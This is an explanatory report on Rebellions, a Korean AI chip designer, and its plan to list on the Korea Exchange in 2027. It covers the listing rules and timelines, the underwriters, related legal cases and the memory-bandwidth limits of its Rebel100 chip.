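# Rebellions' plan to list its shares in Korea in 2027, and how to judge it

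## The company and the listing plan it announced

Rebellions is a South Korean company that designs chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 8 July 2026, its co-founder and chief executive, Park Sunghyun, told Reuters that he plans to list its shares in Korea in the first half of 2027. He said Korea is the priority and the company might later list in the United States through American depositary receipts (ADRs), which are US-traded certificates that represent shares of a foreign company. 황 (2026) reported in *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토* that Rebellions would finish its listing documents by the end of 2026 and then choose the first or second quarter depending on market conditions.

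The plan has drawn attention partly because the Korean state owns some of the shares. The government invested 250 billion won in Rebellions through its National Growth Fund in March 2026, under its policy of "sovereign AI", meaning AI models, chips and data centres that do not depend on foreign suppliers. Gordon (2026), in *Rebellions CEO Sunghyun Park bets Korea’s sovereign AI push will pay off*, suggests that the company may be the clearest test of whether such a policy can produce competitive products.

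### What an IPO is for

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange. Until then, a company like Rebellions raises money privately by agreeing a price with a handful of funds and large firms, which then have few ways to sell their shares.

In an IPO, a company can issue new shares and spend the proceeds on its next chip. Existing shareholders can also sell shares they already hold, in which case the money goes to them and not to the company. An offering can include both, so a buyer needs to know the proportions. Either way, once the company is listed, earlier investors can sell their remaining shares on the public market, and the company must publish its accounts regularly.

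New shares also dilute the old ones, so the listing price matters a lot to existing owners. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers value Rebellions at 3.4 trillion won before the sale and pay 340 billion won for new shares. The company is then worth 3.74 trillion won, and the new shareholders own 340/3,740 of it, or about 9 percent. If buyers accept only half the initial valuation, the same 340 billion won buys 340/2,040 of the company, or about 17 percent, so the existing owners give up nearly twice as large a stake to raise the same sum. A founder who expects sales to grow soon therefore has a reason to delay the listing, provided the company has enough cash to wait.

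### What Rebellions makes and what it owns

Rebellions sells chips for inference, which means running an AI model that has already been trained. A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly measures the model's errors in predicting text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. During inference the weights don't change. When a user types a question, the chip passes it through the weights to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), then repeats the whole pass for each further token until the answer is complete.

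Answering a single question takes far less computing than training a model, but Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* that inference needs vastly more computing in total. A developer pays for a training run once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it. Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Gordon that inference is "highly cost-sensitive", and Park sells his chips on that basis. He claims a single measure for them: "Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt."

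Almost all of this work is multiplying long lists of numbers together and adding up the results. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that made Nvidia the dominant supplier of AI hardware, can do this and much else, including training. Rebellions designs neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips specifically for the arithmetic of neural networks. An NPU's designers can leave out circuits that serve other purposes and use the space and electricity for multiplying and moving data. Moving data matters because the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for each round of tokens.

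This specialisation has drawbacks. Many AI developers write their software with Nvidia's programming tools, so an NPU maker has to supply a compiler, a program that translates a customer's model into instructions for the new chip, and persuade the customer to use it. A chip designed closely around today's models may also run the next kind poorly. An NPU doesn't have to replace a GPU, however. 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목*, describes a trend towards servers that mix the two, in which GPUs do the heavy general computation and NPUs do some of the inference at lower power. Someone then has to decide which operations run on which chip, and both manufacturers have to disclose enough about their products for the chips to work together.

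Rebellions is also "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays another company, in this case Samsung, to make them. It owns its designs, its software and whatever contracts it has won, and it employs the engineers. Not owning a factory spares it an enormous investment, but it also means Rebellions cannot increase output on its own. It needs production capacity from Samsung and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a supplier such as SK hynix, the leading HBM maker. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Samsung and the memory supplier receive part of the price of every chip Rebellions sells.

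The limit may already matter. The company's chief financial officer, Shin Sung-kyu, said in July that it could not supply enough chips to meet demand, according to Kim (2026), in *Japanese Firm Sohbank Sets Sights on Domestic NPU Company*. But a company preparing to sell shares has an incentive to say this, and an outsider would need to see the order book to tell whether a shortage of chips or a shortage of orders is limiting sales.

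### From founding to the agreement with Nvidia

Park earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Intel, SpaceX and the bank Morgan Stanley. At SpaceX he designed chips for the Starlink satellite network. In 2020 he returned to Korea and founded Rebellions with several others, including Jinwook Oh, who had designed AI chips at IBM, and Hyo-eun Kim, who had worked on deep learning at a medical AI startup. Oh is now chief technology officer. He recalls that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked whom the rebellion was against, he and Park laughed and answered that in the end it was Nvidia.

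Rebellions' first chips, the Atom and Atom Max, went into mass production in 2023, and Dina cites a trade-press report that customers in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States have installed them. In 2024 Rebellions merged with Sapeon, another Korean designer of AI chips, which the SK Group backed. Samsung invested in the combined company in 2025. As a result, the company's shareholders now include Samsung, which manufactures its chips, SK hynix, the country's main supplier of HBM, and SK Telecom, a large customer.

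In March 2026, Rebellions held a pre-IPO round, a private sale of shares shortly before a planned listing. 전 (2026) reported in *리벨리온, 6400억 투자 유치...기업가치 3.4조* that the round raised 640 billion won and valued the company at 3.4 trillion won, about $2.3 billion.

The business that investors would be buying into has changed since then. On 30 June Rebellions said it was acquiring SqueezeBits, a Korean company whose software makes AI models smaller and cheaper to run. Wang (2026), in *AI chip startup Rebellions' acquisition of SqueezeBits signals push beyond hardware*, interprets the purchase as part of an effort to become a supplier of complete AI infrastructure. Rebellions is also working with the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron on server modules. Selling whole servers can bring in more revenue per customer than selling chips, but much of that revenue pays for other companies' parts, so sales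 growth after the change will not be directly comparable with growth from selling chips.

The listing came into some doubt in August, when Bloomberg reported that Huang had met Park at Nvidia's headquarters in California and that the two companies were in early talks about a technical partnership, an investment or possibly an acquisition. A full takeover would presumably have ended the IPO plan. In mid-September 권 still found nothing confirmed, and noted that a foreign buyer might need the Korean government's approval if Rebellions' technology counts as strategic.

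The outcome so far is the mildest of the three possibilities. On 9 November Nvidia, SK Telecom and Rebellions signed a memorandum of understanding to connect Nvidia's GPUs with Rebellions' NPUs in SK Telecom's data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026). They will use NVLink Fusion, a programme through which Nvidia lets other firms' processors into its server racks. Nvidia presents the arrangement as a contribution to Korea's sovereign AI, which is slightly odd because the system is built on Nvidia's own platform. A memorandum like this normally records an intention and does not oblige anyone to buy anything. But it gives Rebellions a route to customers who already run Nvidia equipment, and leaves the company independent and free to list.

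### How the target date moved

Rebellions was preparing to list by mid-2024, when it chose Samsung Securities as lead underwriter (the bank in charge of preparing, pricing and selling the shares), according to an article by Lisa on the Korean business site Seoulz. Lisa wrote that the company planned to list on Kosdaq, the Korea Exchange's market for smaller and technology companies. By July 2026 it was instead aiming for Kospi, the main market.

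The listing date also slipped. Observers had expected an IPO as early as 2026, since Rebellions already had revenue of 32 billion won in 2025, far more than its Korean rivals, but in interviews in July Park moved the target to the first half of 2027. *Korean NPU makers seek track records ahead of potential IPOs* (Nam, 2026) attributes the delay to a wish for a stronger track record and a higher valuation. According to *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (박, 2026), public investors may refuse to pay what private investors paid if Korea's AI chip startups list before mass production and customer orders can support their valuations. These startups are valued in the trillions of won, with sales in the billions or tens of billions. Rebellions' March valuation was a little over 100 times its 2025 revenue, and the highest ratio among the three companies 박 compares is about 800.

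Rebellions is still in the greatest hurry to list. FuriosaAI, which turned down a takeover offer from Meta in 2025, is looking at the second half of 2028, and DEEPX, which makes low-power chips for devices, wants to break even before it considers listing. Rebellions plans to get mass production and deliveries of its second-generation chip, the Rebel100, properly under way before it lists. The choice of quarter matters because an offering in the second quarter of 2027 could include audited accounts for all of 2026, which should show the first Rebel100 sales, while one early in the first quarter would come too soon for those accounts.

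Another possible explanation for the slower pace has less to do with the company. In August, *리벨리온, '초기 투자사' KB증권과 IPO 완주한다…한투는 결별* (전, 2026) cited an unnamed person in the Korean chip industry, who said that the authorities had grown conservative about new listings after trouble with recent ones, and that Rebellions was studying those cases and preferred not to force the matter. This is a single anonymous source, but the cause of the delay matters for judging whether the date will slip again. Deliveries of the Rebel100 will resolve the delay if thin sales caused it, but they will not be enough if the cause was regulators or market sentiment.

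The mood had not improved by 25 November, when Gordon wrote in a profile that the market was sceptical of AI stocks for the time being and that a number of data centre companies had shelved their IPOs. Gordon wrote that Rebellions "eventually" wants public investors to back a risky bet. Park remained hopeful and argued that his backers make Rebellions stronger than any American competitor. Even if he is right, that offers little protection if investors are avoiding the whole sector in the spring.

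### What is settled and what is only intended

The merger is complete, the March investors have set a private price, and the company has banks working on the listing. Rebellions replaced one underwriter, Korea Investment & Securities, with KB Securities because Korea Investment had agreed to handle the listing of Dnotitia, a startup run by Sapeon's former chief technology officer. He and two colleagues are on trial, accused of taking Sapeon's chip designs and source code, valued in the case at 28 billion won. An underwriter sees a company's most sensitive technical and financial papers, and Rebellions did not want the same firm reading both companies' papers. Samsung Securities remains the lead underwriter, and Hwang also named JP Morgan in July. KB Securities was an early investor in Rebellions, so it already has an interest in the price of the shares it will help to sell.

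Nearly everything else in the plan is an intention. Park has named the half-year in which he hopes to list on the Kospi, said the timing depends on the market, and raised the possibility of a later American listing. In the July interview with Kim, he said that taking state money had made it important to commit to the Korean capital market, but he also called listing on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange a dream of his as a founder.

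The first firm evidence would be an application to the Korea Exchange for a preliminary listing review, which comes before any public sale of shares. According to 박, Rebellions intended to apply by the end of 2026. 황 says only that the documents would be ready by then, which is a weaker commitment. As of early December, Rebellions has a few weeks left to do either. If it has not applied by January, it will find a first-quarter listing very hard to achieve.

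Somebody who has to judge the offering will need answers to these questions, roughly in the order in which a listing raises them:

1. Will the Korea Exchange admit a company whose sales are still so small beside its valuation, and by which route?
2. Does the Rebel100 deliver the savings in money and electricity that Park claims, on the models customers actually run?
3. Who is paying for the chips, and would they still buy if they were not shareholders or under encouragement from the government?
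4. Who owns Rebellions, what does each owner want from the listing, and when may they sell?
5. What price for the shares could the company's sales and prospects support, given that the last private investors paid on the basis of 3.4 trillion won?
6. Is a later listing in the United States a real prospect, and what would it change for people who buy in Korea?

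## Getting approval to list on the Korea Exchange

In Korea, a company must pass an examination by the exchange before it can offer shares to the public. The Korea Exchange (한국거래소) publishes a handbook for applicants to each of its two main markets, *유가증권시장 상장심사 가이드북* (2025) for the Kospi and *코스닥 상장심사 이해와 실무* (2026) for the Kosdaq. Rebellions should easily meet the numerical requirements of either market, even though its sales are small. It is harder to predict what the examiners will think of its business and whether the whole procedure can be completed before the end of June 2027.

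### From hiring a bank to the first trade

A company normally prepares for six months to a year before it applies. It first signs a contract with a lead underwriter, which investigates the company, helps write the application and buys any shares the public doesn't buy. If the offering documents contain a falsehood or leave out something important, investors can sue the company, the underwriter and the accountants for damages. The underwriter therefore has a reason to check carefully, but it also wants the sale to go ahead.

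Rebellions also needs a new auditor. Korean companies usually choose their own, but one that intends to list must ask the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), the financial regulator, to assign one. It must ask at least three months before its financial year ends. A company listing in June 2027 will need an assigned auditor's report on its 2026 accounts, and the deadline for requesting that auditor was the end of September 2026. The Korea Exchange warns applicants about a company that passed the examination but was delayed until another year's accounts had become final. It had no assigned auditor for that year, so the listing failed.

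Companies that use the Kosdaq's technology special listing, a route for firms with strong technology but weaker finances, must also have specialist agencies grade their technology and business prospects before they apply. A company normally needs an A from one agency and at least a BBB from another, but a single A is enough if its expected market value is 500 billion won or more. MakinaRocks, a Korean company that makes AI software for industry, received two A grades in November 2025 and announced on 3 March 2026 that it had passed the exchange's examination, according to Asia Business Daily's *MakinaRocks Passes Preliminary KOSDAQ Listing Review...AI Company Begins IPO Journey*. The approval came between three and four months after the grades.

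The exchange examines the company in a preliminary listing review. It has 45 business days to give its answer on both the Kospi and the Kosdaq, but it can take longer if a serious issue comes up or the company is slow to supply documents. Its staff read the application and question the company's managers, and they usually visit the premises and interview the chief executive. A committee of outside experts then votes. If the Kosdaq committee rejects a company, the company can object once, within seven days. On the Kospi, a rejected company has to fix the problem and apply again.

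The examiners first check the numerical requirements, then judge whether the business can last, whether its management is transparent and stable, and whether investors have adequate protection. On whether the business can last, the Kosdaq handbook has chapters on the persistence of sales, customers, unpaid bills and unsold inventory. These are difficult subjects for a chip company that has just started selling a new product. The examiners also look at dealings with related parties. Rebellions has many of these because Samsung and SK Telecom both own its shares and do business with it. The exchange will want evidence that the terms are ones unrelated companies would accept.

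Applying to list also restricts what a company can do before its shares start trading. On the Kospi, an approval can lapse if the company merges, gets a new largest shareholder or issues new shares to a chosen investor during that time, and the exchange considers the effect serious. This matters for Rebellions because of its talks with Nvidia. A private sale of new shares to Nvidia or anyone else would be safe only before the application or after the listing. Buying a company the size of SqueezeBits during the review might also raise questions.

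After approval, the company files a securities registration statement with the Financial Services Commission, which handles it through the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS). The statement describes the business, its risks, its accounts, the bank's valuation and how the company will use the money it raises. Prospective buyers should read this document most closely. The exchange points out that listing a company's shares does not guarantee their value, and the prospectus must state that the government does not guarantee it either.

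The company must then wait for the statement to take effect, and the two handbooks give different periods for this. The Kosdaq handbook gives 15 days and the Kospi handbook 15 business days, which is three weeks or more. A cautious planner would use the longer figure. The FSS can demand corrections if it finds the statement inadequate, and the wait then starts again from the day it accepts the corrected version. Adding the final price does not restart the wait. So a dispute over one risk factor or one sales forecast can delay a listing by a month, even after the exchange has approved it.

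Once the statement takes effect, fund managers and other institutions submit bids with the number of shares they want and the price they would pay. The bank and the company set the final price after reviewing the bids. The public then usually has two days to subscribe, and the bank needs another two to four days to allot shares and refund people for any they requested but didn't get. On the Kospi, a company's employee share association can get priority for up to 20 percent of the offering. Trading generally begins 6 to 14 days after the subscription.

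On the first day of trading, the price can range from 60 to 400 percent of the offer price. Lablup, a Korean company whose software manages AI chips in data centres, began trading on the Kosdaq on 3 November 2026 after selling shares at 19,000 won. The price reached 28,350 won and was 23,850 won at 9:17 that morning, according to 이데일리's *래블업, 코스닥 상장 첫날 공모가 대비 25%대↑[특징주]* (2026). It's good news for Rebellions that investors still wanted shares in a small AI infrastructure company in November, but seventeen minutes of trading in a software firm is very weak evidence of demand for a chip designer worth trillions of won.

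### Kospi or Kosdaq

Both markets used to require companies to be profitable. They now also admit unprofitable companies if investors value them highly enough, and the thresholds are low compared with Rebellions' valuation.

| | Kospi | Kosdaq, general route | Kosdaq, technology special listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest test without profits | Expected market value of 1 trillion won | Expected market value of 100 billion won | Market value of 9 billion won or equity of 1 billion won, plus the technology grade |
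| Upper limit on size | None | None | Total assets under 500 billion won |
| Normal review | 45 business days | 45 business days | 45 business days |
| Shortened review | 20 business days, for large profitable companies | 30 business days, for certain large companies | 30 business days, if the company falls in the same category |

Rebellions' March valuation of 3.4 trillion won is more than three times the Kospi's minimum market value and 34 times the minimum for the Kosdaq's general route. Rebellions should also easily meet the Kospi's other conditions, including at least three years in business and 30 billion won of equity. If a company relied on its market value to qualify, the exchange checks that value again after the public sale, so a bad offering could in principle still prevent the listing. The offering price would have to value Rebellions about 70 percent below its March valuation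 for that to happen.

Rebellions may have too many assets to use the technology special listing, which seems the natural route for a chip startup. The route is for small and medium-sized companies, which the exchange defines as those with total assets under 500 billion won. Since 2023 the exchange has also let in some advanced-technology companies that do not legally count as small or medium-sized, for instance because a bigger firm has invested in them, but they still have to meet the limits on sales and assets and cannot be affiliates of a large business group. Rebellions raised 640 billion won in March alone, so unless it spent much of that quickly, its assets at the end of 2026 will be above the limit. It may still qualify, because Korean law lets a company that outgrows the definition keep its status for some years. Outsiders won't know whether that applies after the merger with Sapeon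 until they see which route the company takes.

Rebellions can list on the Kosdaq without using the technology route. When a loss-making company qualifies on its market value instead, small investors usually get extra protection. For three months, the underwriter must buy back shares from retail subscribers who want to sell, at 90 percent of the offer price. Investors can check the registration statement for this term.

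Rebellions can't use the Kospi's 20-day fast-track review, which requires sales of at least 700 billion won in the latest year and a pre-tax profit in each of the last three years. The Kosdaq has a 30-day fast-track review for what the exchange calls excellent large corporations. If Rebellions qualifies as a highly rated technology company worth more than 1 trillion won, it would save three weeks. But it would need the rating first, and if it doesn't already have one, getting it could easily take that long.

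The rules allow Rebellions to list on either the Kospi or the Kosdaq, so the choice depends on what it wants from a market. Kospi companies are larger on average. At the end of June 2025, the Kospi's 962 listings were worth 2,512 trillion won, or about 2.6 trillion won each, while the Kosdaq's 1,796 listings averaged about 226 billion won. Share prices have moved a lot since, but Rebellions would still be an ordinary-sized company on the Kospi and a very large one on the Kosdaq. Kospi companies can also join the Kospi 200, an index that many Korean and foreign funds follow. Funds that copy the index have to buy its members' shares, whatever their managers think of the companies.

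Shares change hands faster on the Kosdaq than on the Kospi. In the first half of 2025, investors traded about 7 trillion won of Kosdaq shares a day, or 1.7 percent of the market's value, compared with 0.4 percent on the Kospi. A company on the Kosdaq will have plenty of people willing to trade its shares, but more of them will be short-term traders, and its price may swing more.

Kosdaq applicants need at least 500 small shareholders, and a common way to meet the rest of the requirement is to offer at least 10 percent of the company. If Rebellions offered 10 percent, all in new shares, at the March valuation, it would raise about 378 billion won. The 109 companies that joined the Kosdaq in 2025 raised 2.5 trillion won in total, so this offering would equal about 15 percent of that amount.

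Park was looking to the Kospi in July, but by 17 September the company was leaning towards the Kosdaq, according to later accounts of a report that day in the newspaper Maeil Business. This evidence is more recent but weaker, because it is second-hand and describes only a leaning. The company isn't committed to either market until it applies. A move to the Kosdaq would make political sense. The exchange is trying to turn the Kosdaq into what its handbook calls a premium market, has written review criteria specifically for AI companies, and promises to support firms in line with state programmes such as the National Growth Fund. 황 describes the fund's purchase of Rebellions shares as the first direct investment under the government's "K-Nvidia" strategy. Officials who want a stronger Kosdaq would presumably be pleased to have the strategy's best-known company there.

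The choice of market matters less to a buyer than the attention it gets suggests. The same regulator reviews the registration statement either way, and Rebellions' sales don't depend on where it lists. The main differences are the index funds, the likely price swings and the buy-back right.

### Counting back from June 2027

The Kospi handbook estimates that a Korean company needs about four months from its application to its first day of trading. Lablup took about five and a half months. It applied on 21 May 2026, and the exchange approved its application on 30 July (양, 2026, *래블업, 코스닥 상장예비심사 승인…공모 절차 돌입*). That review took ten weeks, a little over the 45 business days. Lablup began trading 96 days after the approval, which was 166 days after it applied.

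Lablup had an easier path to approval than Rebellions does. It used the Kosdaq's general route (양, 2026, *멜콘·래블업·엠비디, 코스닥 상장예비심사 승인*), so it did not have to wait for a technology grade. It is also a much smaller and simpler business. Rebellions' examiners have to understand a merger, an acquisition, a state investor and several shareholders who are also trading partners.

The table counts back from a listing on 30 June 2027, the last day of the half-year that Park named. The first column uses the handbooks' time limits, on the assumption that nothing goes wrong and the company files each document immediately. The second uses Lablup's actual intervals.

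| Step | With no delays | At Lablup's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Trading starts | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| Public subscribes | Mid-June | Mid-June |
| Company files registration statement | About 12 May | Mid-May at the latest |
| Exchange approves | About 11 May | 26 March |
| Company applies for review | About 8 March | 15 January |
| Underwriter gives notice of the application (Kosdaq only) | 31 January | 30 November 2026 |
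| Company asks for an assigned auditor for 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 |

The notice in the second-to-last row is needed because the Korea Exchange tells the FSS every two months which companies intend to apply to the Kosdaq, and the accountants' professional body picks some of them at random for a check of their accounts. The underwriter must give notice by 30 September for an application in November or December, by 30 November for January or February, and by 31 January for March or April. A company that misses the date may not be able to apply when it wants to. If Rebellions did turn towards the Kosdaq in mid-September, it had about two weeks to give notice in time to apply in 2026.

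Companies are picked for the check by chance, and being picked can delay a listing. If the check is unfinished when the committee votes, the exchange advises the company to wait for the result before filing the registration statement. If the check finds serious accounting violations, such as ones that lead to a fine or a referral to prosecutors, the application ends.

Nothing made public by early December shows that Rebellions has applied to either market. The exchange announces Kospi applications in a press release and on its disclosure website, KIND, so an application there would be public. The notice to the Kosdaq passes between the bank and the exchange, so it may not become public.

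These dates make a first-quarter listing very unlikely. Even if Rebellions had applied in the first days of December, it would list in April on the handbook's four-month estimate. Applying on 31 December would mean listing at the end of April on that estimate, or on 15 June at Lablup's pace. Only a fast track or an unusually quick review could bring the listing forward to March. A second-quarter listing is still quite feasible, but if Rebellions applies after about mid-January, it would have to get through the process faster than Lablup to list by the end of June.

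If Rebellions lists in spring, the exchange would also review its 2026 accounts. A company that applies before those accounts are final first submits its accounts for 2025 and the first half of 2026, and must add the full 2026 accounts when they are ready, usually in March. The exchange then repeats its numerical checks on the new figures, so its examiners, as well as share buyers, would see the first Rebel100 sales. Kospi approval lasts six months, and the exchange can extend it, so a company approved in March can wait out a bad month in the market.

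*IPO 시장 4분기 '기지개'…AI·로봇 앞세워 22곳 상장 채비* (이, 2026) reported that fewer than half as many companies had listed in Korea by the end of September as in 2025. Another 22, with AI and robotics firms prominent among them, were trying to list before the end of December. How they fare will influence what the banks tell Park in January.

### The banks and the Dnotitia trial

In August, 전 reported that KB Securities had replaced Korea Investment & Securities. The article did not mention JP Morgan, one of the banks named in July, but nothing suggests that JP Morgan has left. A large American bank would help find foreign buyers, particularly if Rebellions later wants a listing in the United States.

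KB Securities has ties to Rebellions beyond its early investment. In May 2026, Rebellions announced that it would work with KB Financial, KB Securities' parent group, on AI infrastructure using Rebellions' chips. KB Securities will therefore help assess a company that it has invested in and that may sell to KB Securities' sister companies. This is legal and not unusual in Korea, where a few big groups do much of the business. It makes Samsung Securities' checks more important, but Samsung Securities belongs to the same group as Samsung Electronics, which makes Rebellions' chips and owns shares in the company. JP Morgan is the only one of the three banks without an obvious tie to Rebellions through its corporate group.

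The criminal case behind Korea Investment's replacement concerns Chung Moo-kyoung, Sapeon's former technology chief and the founder of Dnotitia. Prosecutors say that he and two colleagues took the chip technology while they still worked at Sapeon, and the charges include breaking the law that protects industrial technology. An unnamed person in the chip industry said that worry about the legal risk was the main reason for changing banks.

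The trial was still going on as of August, so the central accusation remains unproved. It is established that Chung held the post at Sapeon and founded Dnotitia, and that the three face charges. The court has to decide whether they took the material and whether it counts as protected technology. The material's valuation of 28 billion won is also part of the accusation, and the defendants would probably dispute it.

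Rebellions is on the side of the alleged victim, so a conviction would not threaten its listing. An acquittal would be worse for the company, because a competitor could then keep using the know-how at issue. The harm would depend on whether Sapeon's designs still matter to Rebellions. Its Atom chip went into production before the merger, so the older products don't rely on Sapeon's designs. Rebellions should explain in its registration statement whether the Rebel100 does. The exchange reviews lawsuits and disputes, and will probably ask about this.

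The case is a far bigger problem for Dnotitia than for Rebellions. Dnotitia's chief executive would have to persuade the Korea Exchange that his management is stable and transparent while he is on trial.

### How the Fadu listing went wrong

Korean investors already have bad memories of Fadu, a chip designer that listed on the strength of its prospects. Like Rebellions, Fadu is fabless. It designs controllers, which manage the flow of data in the solid-state drives used in data centres. It joined the Kosdaq in August 2023 through the technology special listing, at 31,000 won a share, which valued it at about 1.5 trillion won. NH Investment & Securities led the offering, and Korea Investment & Securities was the joint underwriter.

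Fadu's registration statement forecast sales of 120.2 billion won for 2023. The company had sold nearly 18 billion won in the first quarter, so the forecast depended on sales rising sharply. Instead, Fadu sold only 59 million won of products in the second quarter and 321 million in the third, together about 0.3 percent of the forecast for the year. Sales for the whole year were roughly 22.5 billion won, less than a fifth of the forecast.

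The timing did more damage than the shortfall. The second quarter ended on 30 June and the public subscribed for shares in late July, so investors relied on first-quarter results when a disastrous second quarter was already over. The figures came out in November, and the share price fell by the daily limit of 30 percent the next day. Fadu blamed an unexpectedly deep slump in the data storage market. The slump was real, and customers did cut their orders, but Fadu had very few customers and was better placed than any outsider to notice that they had stopped buying.

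Shareholders sued Fadu and both underwriters in 2024. The FSS investigated, and in December 2025 prosecutors indicted members of Fadu's management, accusing them of hiding from investors that a major customer had halted its orders. The exchange suspended trading in the shares while it considered whether to delist Fadu, and let trading resume in early 2026. As with Dnotitia, the charges are unproven. The court has yet to decide what the managers knew in July 2023, but the sales figures are not in dispute.

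The authorities have since closed the most obvious gap. The FSS now expects a company's registration statement to include provisional sales and profits for recent months, up to the month before it files. Under this rule, buyers of Fadu shares would have seen that its sales had collapsed. Since the end of 2023 the exchange has also published each underwriter's record of past listings, so investors can check how the companies it brought to market have done.

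In January 2025 the government announced a wider reform of listing and delisting. The Korea Exchange's resulting amendment, *코스닥시장 상장규정 시행세칙 일부개정세칙*, provides for higher minimum sales and market values to stay on the Kosdaq and removes a stage from the delisting process. These rules are mainly meant to remove small, failing companies. A firm with tiny sales can stay if its market value is high enough, so the rules might not have affected Fadu even at its worst.

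The same amendment changes how the exchange measures profit. Korean startups often raise money by selling shares that the investor can convert or redeem, and accounting rules can treat these shares as debt. When the company becomes more valuable, this debt grows on paper and the company books a loss, although it has spent no money. The exchange can now exclude such losses from its profit test. Rebellions does not need to pass that test, but readers of its accounts should still separate these losses from the money it spends on engineers and chips.

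Like Fadu, Rebellions has a new product, a limited number of customers and a valuation that only makes sense if sales multiply, all of which matter when judging its forecast. Its advantages include 32 billion won of product sales in 2025 and, probably, a full year of Rebel100 figures to show. The most useful check on its registration statement will be to multiply the latest monthly sales by twelve and compare the result with the company's forecast for the year. If the forecast is much higher, the statement should list the orders expected to make up the difference and disclose whether customers can cancel them.

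## Checking what the chip can do

Any forecast of orders for the Rebel100 assumes that it can run customers' models more cheaply than Nvidia's chips. Rebellions has shown that the chip can run large models, and its main specifications match those of the H200, which Nvidia began selling in 2024. The company has published much less about the chip's cost and electricity use per answer, although Park sells it on those grounds.

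### Why memory speed sets the limit

A chip running a language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the question's tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to read every weight the model uses from memory. Chips can multiply numbers much faster than memory can deliver them, so the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle during decoding. Rebellions' *Peta-Scale SoC for Massive AI Serving* (2025), a white paper on the Rebel100, describes prefill as limited by computing and decoding as limited by memory.

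This gives a simple upper bound on how fast one user can receive an answer:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. A chip running a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, must read 70 gigabytes (GB) per token. The Rebel100's published bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes (4,800 GB) per second, which limits it to about 69 tokens per second (4,800 ÷ 70). The limit falls to 34 at 16 bits per weight and rises to 137 at 4 bits, though storing weights with fewer bits can make a model's answers worse.

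Rebellions says the chip produces 56.8 tokens per second for a single user on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) reported this as the vendor's figure. If the weights were at 8 bits, the result is 83 percent of the theoretical limit, which would be very good. But Rebellions also gives an "effective" bandwidth of 2.7 terabytes per second, which would allow only 39 tokens per second at 8 bits. Either the 2.7 terabytes describes something narrower than the whole memory system, or the test used fewer bits or some other shortcut, and the company should explain which.

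No operator would run such an expensive chip for one person. It would instead group many users into a batch. The chip then reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for everybody in the batch. It must also read each user's cache, the stored results from the earlier part of that user's conversation. So for a batch of B users the bound becomes:

*total tokens per second ≤ B × bandwidth ÷ (weights + B × cache per user)*

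For Llama 3.3 70B, a conversation of 4,000 tokens needs a cache of about 0.66 GB at 8 bits. On the Rebel100's published bandwidth, the limits are:

| Users in the batch | Data read for each round of tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 68 | 68 |
| 16 | 80 GB | 60 | 950 |
| 64 | 112 GB | 43 | 2,700 |

With 64 users, each person waits somewhat longer, but the chip does 40 times as much work. The Rebel100's memory can hold the model and about 110 such conversations. If conversations were much shorter, the chip could serve more people, but beyond roughly 200 at once, the speed of its arithmetic would become the bottleneck.

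Batching makes it easy to compare chips unfairly. In MLPerf, the industry's main set of standard speed tests, eight of Nvidia's B300 chips produced 107,317 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B, according to Digital Today. That is about 13,400 per chip, or 236 times Rebellions' 56.8. Most of the difference comes from the number of users served at once, so the ratio is almost no help in judging which chip is better.

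### How Rebellions built the Rebel100

The Rebel100 consists of four identical dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Each die measures 320 square millimetres and has 16 processing cores and its own 36 GB stack of HBM, giving the chip 144 GB in total. Samsung makes the dies on its 4-nanometre process and joins them with its own packaging method. Small dies are easier to manufacture than large ones because a flaw ruins less silicon. But Tom's Hardware notes that the Rebel100 uses considerably more silicon than the H200 to reach similar performance, which will make it harder for Rebellions to undercut Nvidia's price.

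Because the chip is split into four dies, a core often needs data from the memory beside another die. Rebellions connects the dies with UCIe, an industry standard for such links. Each link carries one terabyte per second with a delay of 11 nanoseconds, so software can treat the four dies as one processor. The company described the design in February 2026 at ISSCC, a leading conference on chip design. When many cores start together, power can surge to as much as twice the chip's rated level, so the engineers made the cores start at slightly different times and added four dies of capacitors to steady the supply.

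The links between packages are much slower than the links inside one. The Rebel100 communicates with other cards over two standard server connections, called PCI Express, which together carry about 0.25 terabytes per second. Nvidia's own links carry 0.9 terabytes per second on the H200 and 1.8 on the B200. Link speed matters for models too large for one card, because the cards must exchange results many times for every token. The November agreement to use Nvidia's links won't help the Rebel100, because it concerns a later Rebellions chip, the R200, according to 안, 박 and 권 (2026), in *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*.

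Rebellions used to call the Rebel100 REBEL-Quad, and the chip appeared under that name at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025. TechInsights' *Rebellions REBEL-Quad Champions a Chiplet-First Strategy for Large-Scale AI Inference* (2026) still used the old name in February for a chip with the same four dies, number formats and power limit. The links in Rebellions' own white paper also contain the old name. Anyone counting the company's products should therefore treat the two names as one chip.

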